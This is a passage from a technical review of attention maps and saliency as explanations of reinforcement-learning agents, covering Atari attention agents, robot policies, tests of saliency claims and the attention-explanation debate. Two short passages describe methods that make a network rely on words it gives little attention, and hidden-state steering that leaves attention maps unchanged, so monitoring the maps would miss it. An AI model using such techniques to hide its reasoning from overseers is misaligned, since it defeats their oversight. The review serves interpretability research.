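| Space Invaders | 3,867 | 9,359 | 1,847 | 1,549 |

Sparse FLS did about as well as the network without attention. Its average score is higher in five games, but the scores vary too much (the standard deviation in Space Invaders is 13,230) to safely conclude that it is better.

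Dense FLS's lower scores seem to come mostly from losing the positions of the grid cells rather than from its sharper map, with Beam Rider as the main exception. Its fine grid was too large for the graphics card's memory unless the module added the cells together, which discards their positions. The third column shows that adding the cells together also lowers the coarse version's scores. Dense FLS scored higher than this summed coarse version in four of the six games.

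Keeping the whole grid can make the attention map useless as an explanation. If every number inside the SoftPlus module is zero, each cell gets a weight of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, and the later layers can scale the features back up. The agent would then play like an ordinary network while displaying a blank map. An averaging module avoids this problem because an even map would lower the agent's score.

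Nikulin and colleagues also compared the maps with recordings of where human players looked. Dense FLS, whose maps they describe as crisp and easy to interpret, scored below the chance level of zero on one measure, with −0.14 in Ms. Pac-Man and −0.23 in Space Invaders. No design was best across the games.

### Throwing most of the image away

The agent in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* (Tang, Nguyen and Ha, 2020) cuts a 96 by 96 colour image into 529 overlapping patches of 7 by 7 pixels and chooses ten of them. Its controller, a small LSTM that decides on an action, receives only the coordinates of the ten patch centres (20 numbers), not the contents of the patches.

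The patches choose the ten by a kind of vote. If $X$ is a table with one row of 147 pixel values per patch, the agent computes

$$A = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{(XW_k)(XW_q)^\top}{\sqrt{147}}\right)$$

where $W_k$ and $W_q$ turn each patch into a key and a query of four numbers each. Every row of $A$ adds up to 1 and shows how one patch divides its vote among all 529. Adding up each column gives the votes a patch has received, and the ten patches with the most votes win. This is hard attention without a random draw.

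A small change in $W_k$ usually leaves the winners unchanged, so the agent can learn little from gradients. Tang and colleagues instead used an evolutionary method, which tests a population of 256 agents and generates new ones with parameters close to those of the most successful. This is practical because the whole agent has only 3,667 parameters, compared with 445,955 in a PPO agent for the same task.

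Tang and colleagues' agent averaged 914 in a car-racing game that counts as solved at 900 points, while the PPO agent averaged 865. It also averaged 1,125 in a Doom task that counts as solved at 750, where the player dodges fireballs. The team then altered the games without retraining the agents. When they changed the colours of the road and grass, their agent still scored 866, while the PPO agent fell to 505. They acknowledge that these alterations suit an attention-based agent, because none changed the objects that matter.

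Other changes did make the agent fail. The car crossed to a fake road beside the real one, and when a cat video replaced the grass, it stopped at the cat. Tang and colleagues also retrained the agent with random noise in place of the grass. All ten patches then landed on the noise instead of the road, yet the agent scored 577. The positions of the noise presumably indicated to the controller where the road was not. Someone looking at the patches could easily conclude that the agent was attending to the wrong thing.

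Pinto and Tavares (2025), in *Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects*, replaced the square patches with regions of similar colour, which cut the number of candidates in the racing game from 529 to about 13. Their agent passes on only the centre of one region. It scored 910 in the racing game, against 889 for a patch-based agent they trained on the same budget. In Doom, the two agents were statistically indistinguishable, although the region-based agent ignored the fireballs. It attended to the rightmost monster and moved rhythmically from side to side, which works because the monsters aim at where the player is standing.

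The patch-based agent selects fireballs, but Pinto and Tavares suspect that its controller may also move to a fixed rhythm and ignore where they are. Discarding the rest of the image ensures that the controller gets no other information from the current frame, but the controller may not use everything it receives. The discarded patches still have some influence, since they help determine which ten patches the agent keeps.

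### A mask for an agent that is already trained

All of these designs require training a new agent. Shi, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Discovering of Causal Features*, instead froze a trained agent and trained a second network, SSINet, to produce a mask for each image. The mask gives every pixel a value between 0 and 1, and multiplying the image by the mask darkens the pixels with low values.

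SSINet learns from 50,000 images and the actions the agent chose for them. If $s_i$ is an image, $g(s_i)$ its mask, $f$ the frozen agent and $a_i$ the action it originally chose, training minimises

$$L = \sum_i \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert f(g(s_i) \odot s_i) - a_i \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert g(s_i) \rVert_1$$

The first term grows when the agent acts differently on the masked image, and the second grows with the total brightness of the mask. The best mask therefore shows as little of the image as possible while keeping the agent's action almost the same.

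The resulting maps have the same resolution as the image, but they depend on the setting $\alpha$, and no value of $\alpha$ gives the one correct map. In Duckietown, a driving simulator, raising $\alpha$ shrank the bright area to the nearby parts of the lane markings and their inner edges.

SSINet is closer to post-hoc explanation than to interpretability by design, because the original agent acts without the mask. Shi and colleagues tested the agent with and without the mask on ten driving maps, nine of which it had not seen in training. On all but one map, the average return was higher with the mask. They take this as evidence that the mask shows the task-relevant information. But if the mask had removed only things the agent ignored, the agent would have driven the same way. The improvement suggests that the mask hid scenery that had been distracting the agent, and an explanation of the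 agent's mistakes would need to show that scenery.

### The Interpretable Feature Extractor

An attention map can also highlight the wrong locations. Pham and Cangelosi call this the spatial-preservation problem and try to solve it with their Interpretable Feature Extractor (IFE). It arises because researchers usually draw an attention map by stretching a small grid to the size of the image, even though the grid's cells come from overlapping patches.

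Suppose each cell draws on a patch $L$ pixels wide, neighbouring patches start $S$ pixels apart, and the image is $W$ pixels wide. Counting from zero, the true centre of patch $m$ and the place where stretching puts it are

$$\text{true} = mS + \frac{L}{2}, \qquad \text{drawn} = \left(m + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\frac{SW}{W + S - L}$$

In the standard Atari network, which produces a 7 by 7 grid, $L$ is 36, $S$ is 8 and $W$ is 84. The leftmost patch is centred at pixel 18, but stretching puts its centre at pixel 6, an error of 12 pixels, or a seventh of the screen's width. The rightmost patch is off by the same amount in the other direction, and only the middle patch is in the right place.

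Drawing the attention map differently can fix this displacement. Nikulin and colleagues, for instance, spread each weight over the whole patch it came from, though this blurs the map. With either method, the patches overlap, so one object can light up several cells.

The IFE removes both problems by making $S$ equal to $L$, so that each pixel belongs to exactly one cell and the two formulas agree. It has two modules:

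- **Human-Understandable Encoding** applies non-overlapping filters to the last four greyscale frames. Two small layers then turn each cell's features into a score, a softmax turns the scores into a single attention map, and the module multiplies each cell's features by its weight.
- **Agent-Friendly Encoding** takes the weighted grid and processes it with ordinary overlapping filters, using layers from the deep IMPALA network.

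The second module was added because non-overlapping filters learn less efficiently. Pham and Cangelosi attribute this to a loss of parameter sharing, but a non-overlapping filter still applies the same weights at every position. A more likely reason is that the same object produces different filter outputs depending on where the cell boundaries cut it.

They added the IFE to a fast version of Rainbow and trained it for 50 million frames on each of 57 Atari games. The published table labels the larger figures for the 57 games as medians and the smaller ones as means. This report swaps the labels because they are almost certainly reversed, as Atari means are normally far above the medians.

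| Human-normalised score, 57 games | Median | Mean |
|---|---:|---:|
| No attention | 139.8% | 922.4% |
| Attention with overlapping filters | 146.0% | 955.5% |
| Human-Understandable Encoding only | 133.5% | 896.2% |
| Full IFE | 157.2% | 944.4% |

Using the IFE does not appear to lower the agent's score, and using only its first module lowers it only slightly. The evidence that the IFE plays better than Mott and colleagues' agent is weaker. Pham and Cangelosi compared the two on only six games, where the IFE's median was 1,550% and the older agent's was 1,513%. Across all 57 games, the older agent's published median of 407.1% is much higher than the IFE's, although the older agent trained for longer.

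Pham and Cangelosi, again judging by eye, report that the maps are clear and accurate in every game. They also mention that an agent stuck doing nothing produced blurred maps, and that they had to repeat training in games such as Tennis and Montezuma's Revenge.

A less obvious limit of the design is that each cell's score depends only on the pixels inside that cell. The rest of the screen affects the map only when the softmax compares the scores. A ghost in Ms. Pac-Man therefore gets the same score whether it is next to the player or across the maze. The map can show precisely which objects the agent has learned to notice, but it does little to explain why one of them mattered at that moment.

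### Tying image regions to named concepts

None of these maps labels the objects it highlights. *Learning to Explain* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates an alternative with a frame from the platform game CoinRun, in which the patches showing the hero, a dinosaur and a slime each have their own colour. The paper's experiments with its agent, Concept-PPO, all use Atari games.

People first mark the important objects in a set of game frames, and a separate network learns to imitate their markings. While the agent learns to play, this network supplies the target for its attention. The agent divides the screen into patches, for example 336 patches of 10 by 10 pixels, suppresses those it judges irrelevant and matches the rest with the named concepts. Its training penalises both bad play and disagreement with the human-style markings. The raw score for action $i$ is

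$$\text{score}_i = \sum_c \gamma_c\, \beta_{c,i}$$

where $\gamma_c$ is the average attention that the patches give to concept $c$, and $\beta_{c,i}$ is a learned number for how strongly that concept favours the action.

After five million steps of training, Concept-PPO scored higher than an ordinary PPO agent in five of six games, with gains from 18% in Space Invaders to 76% in Seaquest, but in Pong it scored 20.2 against 20.6. The scores are averages over only five test games each, and the two agents have different networks, so the gains may not be due to the human guidance.

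Thirty people recruited online judged the explanations in three games. On average, about 82% agreed that the agent had labelled a given concept correctly, and over 70% preferred its explanations to those of three other methods. The agent's training rewards agreement with human markings, so these results are good evidence that the training worked, but they measure the explanations' plausibility rather than their faithfulness.

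The formula gives a reason for doubt. The $\gamma_c$ are averages over the whole screen, and by the published equations the frame can affect the action only through them. If they measured only how much of the screen showed a ball or a paddle, they would be almost the same wherever the ball was, and the agent couldn't play Pong. Because it plays nearly perfectly, the attention weights must also carry information about position that the coloured map does not show.

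### Attention maps in robot policies

Vision-language-action models control robots from camera images and a written instruction. They are transformers, which combine information through attention, so researchers can read attention maps from them without adding a module. But these models have many attention layers, and information missing from one layer's map can reach the action through another layer.

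*VLA-Trace* (2026) compares the high-attention regions of two such models, OpenVLA and π0.5, with the outlines of objects in the scene. In both models, these regions matched the robot and the objects together better than the objects alone. During a task that required turning on a stove and putting a moka pot on it, attention moved from the stove to the pot.

Many of these models predict several movements at once. *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) reports that all the movements in a batch attend to the same parts of the image and the same words. An attention map can therefore suggest what the whole batch relates to, but not why one movement differs from the next. For monitoring robots, *OGAM* (2026) proposes weighting attention by its influence on the predicted action and adding it up for each object. Tracking these totals over time shows whether the robot is attending to the object named in its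 instruction.

### The designs side by side

The scores in this table come from different games, learning algorithms and amounts of training, so each drop in score is relative to that design's own baseline.

| Design | What is constrained | Resolution of the map | Cost in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-attention Q-network | LSTM receives one weighted average | 7 × 7 cells | Large loss in Breakout, large gain in Seaquest |
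| Hard-attention Q-network | LSTM receives one cell | 7 × 7 cells | Below soft attention in four of five games |
| Region-sensitive module | Features weighted, all passed on | Coarse grid | None reported with Rainbow; lower in five of six games with PPO |
| Sparse FLS | Features weighted, all passed on | 7 × 7 cells, each drawn over 36 × 36 pixels | None clear |
| Dense FLS | Features weighted, then added up | Fine grid | Lower in five of six games |
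| Patch selection | Controller receives ten positions | 529 patches of 7 × 7 pixels | None in two tasks |
| SSINet | Nothing in the original agent | Every pixel | None, since the agent is unchanged |
| IFE | Features weighted, all passed on | One weight per non-overlapping window | None on average over 57 games |
| Concept-PPO | Action computed from average attention to each concept | Patches of, for example, 10 × 10 pixels | Slight loss in Pong, gains in five games |

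## What an attention map does and does not explain

Mott and colleagues built their attention module mainly for the maps it produces. They laid the maps over recordings of play to work out how the agent solved each game, but conceded that the maps "do not necessarily tell the whole story of decision making". Some of their interpretations have experimental support, but the most interesting ones have very little.

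### Sprites, corridors and tripwires

In most games, the attention heads follow the player's figure, enemies, power-ups and the displayed score. Mott and colleagues describe the score as important for the value estimate.

In Ms. Pac-Man and Alien, where the player moves through a maze, the attention map has a bright band that extends from the player along the corridors ahead. When a ghost is in the way, the band switches to another corridor or the player takes another route. Mott and colleagues call this forward planning.

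They also describe "tripwires". In Breakout, attention is at first spread loosely around the ball. Once the ball passes a certain point, the bright area narrows to a spot on its path, and when the ball gets there, the paddle moves towards it. In Space Invaders, two bright spots travel with the player's ship, one on each side. If a bullet crosses one of them, the ship moves the other way.

These descriptions mix observations from the videos with claims about causes. Anyone can see that a bright spot lies on the ball's path and that the paddle moves when the ball reaches that spot. But the videos don't establish that the ball's arrival there triggers the move, since they could look the same if the LSTM had worked out the timing from earlier frames. In the maze games, the agent may be checking corridors for ghosts without planning in the usual sense of comparing possible futures.

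### Separating "what" from "where"

The red and blue maps from the earlier account of the module compare the content part of each attention logit with its position part. For a query $q$, the two parts are

$$\text{what}_{i,j} = \sum_{l=1}^{8} q_l K_{i,j,l}, \qquad \text{where}_{i,j} = \sum_{l=1}^{64} q_{l+8}\, S_{i,j,l}$$

where $K$ holds the learned keys and $S$ the spatial basis. Mott and colleagues subtracted the position part from the content part, limited the result to between $-\log 10$ and $\log 10$, and multiplied it by the cell's attention weight:

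$$C_{i,j} = A_{i,j} \cdot \text{clip}\left(\text{what}_{i,j} - \text{where}_{i,j},\, -\log 10,\, \log 10\right)$$

Positive values appear red, negative values blue, and values near zero white. If the content part of a cell is 4 and the position part is 1, the difference of 3 is capped at about 2.3. Multiplying this by an attention weight of 0.5 gives 1.15, which looks clearly red. A weight of 0.01 gives 0.023, which looks white, so the colours appear only where the agent is attending.

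In Enduro, one attention head scanned the horizon using both content and position. When a car appeared, the head began to follow it and turned red. One would expect this if the agent first watches a place and then tracks an object.

The colours can mislead because the softmax responds only to differences between cells. If the content part were 5 in every cell, it would push every cell towards red without affecting the attention map. A safer measure would compare how much each part varies across the grid.

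### The pasted fish

Atari games are predictable enough for an agent to do well by memorising a routine, and its attention might then follow the enemies without affecting its moves. To rule this out, Mott and colleagues pasted the image of a fish into Seaquest. The fish came from the left at the start of an episode, which never happens in training. They changed only the picture, so the fish did not exist in the game's program and the submarine could not destroy it.

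The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it, fired and turned away. The fish was still there, so the agent turned back and fired again. This is good evidence that, at least in Seaquest, the agent responds to enemies it sees and does not merely replay a routine. It is much weaker evidence about tripwires or planning, which would need separate interventions. For the Breakout tripwire, one could stop the ball just short of the bright spot and check whether the paddle still moves.

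### Agreement with perturbation saliency

Mott and colleagues also compared their maps with the blur-based saliency maps of Greydanus and colleagues. They let the agent play more than 200 normal frames, then fed it the last frame repeatedly, each time with a blur in a different place. In Ms. Pac-Man, the places where a blur changed the output matched the attention map well.

Some of this agreement follows from the agent's design. The agent takes information from the current frame only through the attention module, so blurring a cell with almost no attention weight can hardly change the output unless the blur itself attracts attention. The agreement is therefore weaker support than it would be if the two methods were independent, although a poor match would have been alarming.

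An attention map alone could not have shown which head affected the policy and which affected the value estimate. Comparing the maps with the effects of blurring parts of the image is more informative. Blurring the area around Ms. Pac-Man, where one head attended, mainly changed the policy. The value estimate was sensitive to paths further ahead, where another head attended. In the feedforward baseline, the value estimate depended mostly on the displayed score.

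### Removing the faint parts of the map

A softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so the agent could in principle collect useful information from hundreds of cells that look dark on the heatmap. To test this, Mott and colleagues set every weight below 10% of the head's largest weight to zero and rescaled the rest to sum to 1. They ran the trained agent 15 times with the cutoff and 15 times without it.

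| Game | Score with the cutoff, relative to the normal score |
|---|---:|
| Breakout | 88% ± 11% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 89% ± 13% |
| Seaquest | 116% ± 29% |
| Space Invaders | 98% ± 12% |

They conclude that performance does not degrade, but the figures are also compatible with a modest loss. The average over the four games, weighted toward the more precise results, is about 93%, with an uncertainty of 7 percentage points. The agent clearly doesn't depend heavily on the dark areas.

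The test does not show that the agent needs the bright areas. Jacovi and Goldberg's erasure test would remove the cells with the highest weights and check whether the action changes. Mott and colleagues report no such experiment, although the fish and the blurred frames provide some evidence of this kind.

### How much of the screen one cell can reflect

The patch of 36 by 36 pixels that each cell draws on follows from the sizes of the filters.

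Each output of the first convolutional layer depends on 8 pixels in each direction, and neighbouring outputs are 4 pixels apart. A filter in the second layer covers four of these outputs in a row. The first accounts for 8 pixels and each of the other three adds 4:

$$8 + 3 \times 4 = 20$$

The second layer moves two outputs at a time, so its own outputs are 2 × 4 = 8 pixels apart. The ConvLSTM's filter covers three of them in a row:

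$$20 + 2 \times 8 = 36$$

The heatmap cell represents a square of roughly 8 by 8 pixels, so the patch covers about 20 times that area.

The ConvLSTM's memory widens the patch that can affect a cell. At each step, a cell also receives the previous memory of its immediate neighbours, which adds 8 pixels on every side. For a frame $n$ steps in the past, the patch is $36 + 16n$ pixels wide, or 116 pixels after five steps. Information could travel from the bottom row of the grid to the top in about 25 steps. This takes less than two seconds, because the agent acts once every four frames and the games run at 60 frames a second.

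These figures are upper limits. A trained network may use only a small part of what it could, and the map can't show how much. A bright cell next to the paddle might hold information about the paddle, a ball two cells away, or where the ball was half a second ago.

### What the map leaves out

Some information never passes through the attention module. The agent's previous action and previous reward go directly to the layers that feed the LSTM, and the LSTM has its own memory of earlier frames. An agent could learn to move left three times after losing a point, and its attention map would not show why.

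The map also omits the values, the lists of numbers that the agent reads from each cell. A cell's contribution to the answer is its weight multiplied by its value. On a given channel, a cell with a weight of 0.6 and a value of 0.1 contributes 0.06, while a cell with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 10 contributes 1, although it looks much darker on the map. The darker cell would survive the 10% cutoff because its weight is a sixth of the other cell's.

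Even if an attention map correctly showed which parts of the screen the agent used, it would not show how the agent used them. In Ms. Pac-Man, ghosts are sometimes dangerous and sometimes vulnerable, and the map could be identical whether the agent was about to flee a highlighted ghost or chase it. Rudin's criticism of the husky heatmaps also applies to attention maps.

Attention maps are more informative than perturbation maps when an agent acts because something is absent. If the agent moves down a corridor because it is empty, an attention map can show that the agent attended to the corridor, but the viewer has to infer that its emptiness was the reason.

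### Testing the stories that people tell about maps

Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers to see how researchers use such maps. In 11 of them, they found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that were based on some kind of saliency map. In all 46, the researchers took bright areas to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they went on to explain its behaviour. Only three claims came with further experimental evidence.

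Two of the three experiments concerned memorisation. In one, researchers added a pellet beside a route that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had followed in training, and the agent went past without collecting it. In the other, they turned a triangular formation in Space Invaders upside down. The agent kept shooting from the left, as it had learned to do, and failed to clear the ships.

Nine of the 46 claims relied on attention maps, and Atrey and colleagues classed none of the nine as tested. Five came from Mott and colleagues, including the planning and tripwire claims, and four from Nikulin and colleagues. The classification is fair for four of Mott and colleagues' claims but slightly harsh for the fifth, that the agent attends to task-relevant things such as enemies, because the fish experiment partly tests it.

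To make such claims testable, Atrey and colleagues propose stating which object is salient, what the agent has supposedly learned about it, and what behaviour results. An experimenter can then change the game in a way that should leave the pattern intact and check whether the pattern holds. They tested three claims this way, using versions of Breakout and Amidar that let them edit the game's state, such as the position of a brick or an enemy, and not just the pixels.

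#### Breakout's tunnel

Atrey and colleagues found evidence against a popular explanation of Breakout saliency maps, that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. Agents often knock a tunnel through one side of the brick wall, which lets the ball bounce around behind it and score quickly, and the tunnel is bright on the maps. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, the brightness should follow the tunnel when the whole wall moves sideways. Instead, saliency on the tunnel weakened when the wall moved left and strengthened when it moved right. The paddle had been on the right, so they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left, but the pattern still did not carry over.

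They conclude that the saliency depends heavily on location and that the explanation does not hold for all tunnels. The agent may still have learned to aim at a tunnel in its usual place. The experiment measured the tunnel's saliency, not where the agent sent the ball, so it gives more reason to doubt the map as evidence of aiming than to doubt that the agent aims.

#### Amidar's score

Amidar is a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure, which suggested the agent was using the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways: resetting it to zero every 5 to 20 steps, replacing it with a random number just as often, fixing it for the whole game, or starting it at 3,000 and counting down. They averaged 50 runs of 1,000 steps for each change.

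All four changes affected how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died early, and the reset and random scores did the most harm. The saliency of the score nevertheless stayed close to its normal course in every case. For the method that masks whole objects, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. (The paper's text calls all but one of these correlations statistically insignificant, but its table shows the opposite: only the fixed score's was insignificant.)

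The maps correctly marked the score as important. But they looked much the same whether the agent was playing well or badly, so they could not show how the agent was using the score.

#### Amidar's enemies

Enemies near the player seemed more salient than distant ones, suggesting that the agent had learned to watch for immediate threats. Atrey and colleagues measured the distance and saliency of five enemies over 1,000 frames, then moved the enemies closer or further away. The table gives the correlation between distance and saliency, which is negative when nearer enemies were more salient.

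| Enemy | Object masking, normal play | Object masking, enemies moved | Blurring, normal play | Blurring, enemies moved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

The −0.298 is probably a misprint for −0.030, which would fit the p-value of 0.35 printed beside it. If so, only one enemy showed the expected pattern to any real extent with object masking.

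Atrey and colleagues also report no correlation for blurring, but their own figures show a weak and statistically significant one for all five enemies in normal play. When they moved the enemies, the correlation disappeared for all but the first enemy. Nearer enemies therefore tended to be brighter in normal play, but mostly not because they were nearer. Something else that changes as enemies approach, such as the player's position in the maze, may have been responsible.

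#### Do these results apply to attention maps?

The agent in these experiments was an ordinary feedforward network, and the maps came from blurring, from masking objects, or from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each pixel. None of the experiments used an attention map, so applying their results to attention maps is an inference.

The argument is fairly strong when the error lies in explaining the agent's behaviour from a bright area, because viewers do this with either kind of map. Nikulin and colleagues, for example, interpreted their own attention maps of Breakout as showing tunnel-digging. The argument is weaker when the error comes from the saliency method. Blurring produces images unlike any the agent has seen, so its reaction may be unrepresentative. Attention weights come from the agent's normal operation and don't have this problem.

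Repeating the experiments on the attention agent would be complicated because the agent has two memories. Atrey and colleagues warn that their approach would not work well for repeated changes to an agent with a memory, since earlier changes could affect later responses.

### The dispute over attention in language models

Language researchers were already arguing about whether attention weights explain anything. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested networks that classify texts, answer questions and predict whether one sentence follows from another. Typically, an LSTM processes a film review in both directions and produces a list of numbers for each word. An attention module takes a weighted average of the lists, which the network uses to classify the review as positive or negative.

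If attention weights explained the decision, the words with the highest weights would matter most to the output. Jain and Wallace compared the ranking of words by attention with their ranking by gradients, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. For film reviews, τ averaged 0.37. It was even lower, about 0.3, when they instead ranked words by how much deleting each one changed the output.

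"Attention is not Explanation" changed a network's attention weights and left the rest of the network alone. In one negative review, attention was concentrated on the word "waste". Shuffling the weights typically changed the output by only 0.006. Even weights chosen to emphasize "was" instead produced the same prediction. The paper points out that the two words can't both be responsible for it.

The LSTM is the likely cause, because it may mix information from the whole review into the list for "was" before the attention module receives it. It would then hardly matter which word gets the weight. When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a simple layer that processes each word separately, τ for film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65.

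Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, reply that the altered weights are weaker evidence than they seem, because the network computes its own weights with parts that were trained together with the rest of it. Weights that an experimenter sets by hand for each text no longer describe that network. They also argue that attention offers "an explanation; not the explanation", so finding an alternative doesn't make the original false.

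"Attention is not not Explanation" proposes several tests of whether attention weights explain a network's output. The simplest is to give every word the same weight and retrain the network. If it performs just as well, the task didn't require attention, and the attention weights can't explain much. Another test is to take the attention weights learned by an LSTM network and impose them on a simpler network that processes each word separately. If they improve its performance, they contain information about which words matter.

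Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained other networks to make the same predictions as the original while using attention weights as different from the original's as possible. The table gives F1 scores, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, for two tasks based on hospital records and two based on film reviews.

| | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short reviews | Long reviews |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
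| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple network, LSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple network, rival's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights helped the simple network on every task. The rival's weights helped just as much for anaemia but much less for diabetes, and for both kinds of review they did much worse than equal weights. So the original weights were not arbitrary. But the rival networks still predicted about as accurately as the originals, and Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that this should worry anyone who hopes to find one faithful explanation in the weights.

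*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) describes a method that trains a network to put less attention on forbidden words while it demonstrably still relies on them. Ordinary training does not reward this, but the result shows that low attention on a word does not prove the network did not use it.

### What a bottleneck changes

Most of the differences between the Atari agent and these text classifiers make the agent's attention map a better explanation. The agent's convolutional layers mix only nearby parts of the picture, and every cell's value includes numbers for its position, so moving the weight to another cell would usually change the answer. In the earlier example with four cells, swapping the ball's weight with that of the empty cell at the bottom right would cut the content number from 9.3 to about 0.3, and an agent playing Pong would lose track of the ball.

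The Atari agent would probably also do badly with equal weights, unlike a design that keeps the whole grid. Mott and colleagues did not train a version with equal weights to test this.

Because of the averaging bottleneck, a region of the current frame had little direct effect on the action if it is dark on all four maps and no bright cell's patch overlaps it. The agent did not necessarily use every bright region, however. The LSTM may ignore an answer, and two heads may return the same information, so that either could change without affecting the action.

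The ConvLSTM weakens even the first claim. Like the LSTM in a text classifier, it can move information between locations before it reaches the attention module, though by only one cell per step. Pham and Cangelosi's non-overlapping filters remove the mixing within a frame. Jain and Wallace suggest hard attention as another remedy.

An attention map may reveal little about a robot model that has no single bottleneck. *STAR* (2026) describes a method that steers a vision-language-action model by altering its hidden states, the numbers it passes from layer to layer. On the same input, steering barely changed how the attention maps in three late layers looked or the share of attention on the task's object, so someone monitoring only the maps would have missed the intervention.

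### Comparing maps with human gaze

Eye-tracking seems to offer an independent standard for judging an attention map. In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) compared the attention of agents with that of skilled human players on six Atari games. The agents had no attention modules, so the researchers used blur-based saliency maps. The agents also often got into situations that good players avoid, so the researchers trained a network on recorded human gaze to predict where a person would look in any frame.

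The correlation between the agents' attention maps and predicted human gaze rose from 0.170 before training to 0.320 after it. Within each game, it rose closely with the score, and the average correlation between the two was 0.813. The gaze predictor itself reached only 0.562 when compared with real gaze, so 0.320 is higher than it seems. However, an untrained network reached more than half of the trained agents' correlation by reacting to conspicuous shapes and colours.

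How far ahead an agent looks for reward also affected the maps. In Breakout, agents that gave little weight to distant rewards focused on the ball, while those that valued distant rewards almost as much as immediate ones focused on the display of remaining lives, which people rarely look at. On average, maps were most human-like when agents gave distant rewards an intermediate weight, which also produced the best scores.

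Guo and colleagues then looked at the frames just before an agent lost a life. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agents' attention maps were less like human gaze than usual, and in one example the agent missed an enemy that a person would have watched. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, the maps were more like human gaze than usual, so a human-like map does not guarantee a good decision. In one frame, the agent's map highlighted both Ms. Pac-Man and the approaching ghost, as human gaze would, but the agent still ran into the ghost.

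Gaze is also an incomplete record of the information people use. A player can notice a ghost at the edge of vision or remember one without looking at it. Krauss and Yairi (2025), in *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning*, tried to address this by training a network to find the smallest parts of the screen from which it could predict a player's next action. The maps for people were sparser than those for agents and closer to human gaze. But Krauss and Yairi acknowledge that nobody can check these maps against a player's inner attention.

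A later experiment gives a rough idea of how much information gaze data leaves out. Krauss and Yairi (2026), in *Estimating Central, Peripheral, and Temporal Visual Contributions to Human Decision Making*, trained networks to predict human actions in 20 games. Hiding everything outside the area around the player's gaze removed 35% to 44% of the networks' advantage over always guessing the most common action. Withholding the gaze data but leaving the whole screen visible removed only 2% to 3%. These figures describe what helps a network predict people's actions, which may differ from what people use to choose them. Even so, they make it hard to treat a difference between an agent's attention map and human gaze as an error in the map.

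### Following attention during training

A single heatmap is easy to over-interpret. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) instead summed saliency over whole objects, averaged it over a fixed set of 50 frames, and tracked each object's share during training. Because the frames stayed the same, any change had to come from the network. They used post-hoc saliency on agents without attention modules, but the same method would work with attention weights.

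One study compared four learning algorithms in Breakout, with ten agents for each. In all the agents, saliency soon shifted from the bricks and the displayed score to the ball and paddle, before performance had improved much. Saliency later returned to the bricks in agents trained with the two Q-learning algorithms, DQN and QR-DQN, reaching about 60% of the total. In agents trained with the two actor-critic algorithms, A2C and PPO, the bricks' final share was about 20%. Scores did not reflect this difference, since QR-DQN scored about as well as A2C and PPO.

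The profiles from the attention maps suggested that the Q-learning agents would be more sensitive to the bricks' appearance than the actor-critic agents. Beylier and colleagues tested this prediction by changing the bricks' colour, and it held. The Q-learning agents lost nearly all of their score, while the actor-critic agents played about as well as before. Changing a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

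Another experiment used a version of Pong with a second ball that earned no reward. Agents gave most of their attention to the useful ball but never stopped attending to the other one. In 100 trials in which an agent could reach only one of the two balls, it usually went for the one with more saliency, but it sometimes chased the useless ball. Swapping the balls' colours did not change these preferences.

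A third experiment used a simulated human arm that had to press one of four buttons. The agents relied more on the sensed position of their joints than on vision, presumably because the buttons never moved. Agents trained with moving buttons attended significantly more to the buttons. This result is harder to interpret than the others because these agents also performed far worse, scoring −4.5 on average against 76.4 for those trained with fixed buttons. They may have attended more to the buttons because they needed to find them, or because they had not yet mastered the task.

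This approach requires someone to decide in advance what counts as an object. Beylier and colleagues note that it can obscure relations such as distance and speed, which are harder to label. In Pong, the correct action depends on whether the ball is above or below the paddle, but the ball and paddle could each keep the same share of attention when that action changes from up to down.

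## How a prototype layer turns comparisons into actions

A prototype layer compares the whole scene, or parts of it, with stored examples called prototypes, and computes the action from the similarity scores. If one prototype shows the ball in Pong above the paddle and another shows it below, the scores can distinguish the two situations. The idea was adapted for agents from ProtoPNet, an image classifier. The best-known agent built this way is the Prototype-Wrapper Network (PW-Net).

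### A scoring sheet for birds

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, a network trained to recognise 200 species of bird. Its convolutional layers turn a 224 by 224 pixel photograph into a 7 by 7 grid, with a list of up to 512 numbers in each cell. A prototype is a list of the same length that stands for part of a bird, such as a sparrow's head. Each species has ten prototypes, so the network has 2,000.

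ProtoPNet measures the distance between each prototype and each of the 49 cells and converts the distances into similarity scores. The 49 scores for one prototype form a heatmap when laid over the photograph. For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest score, which indicates how strongly that part is present anywhere in the picture. The last layer multiplies the 2,000 remaining scores by weights and sums them into a total for each species. A softmax turns the totals into probabilities.

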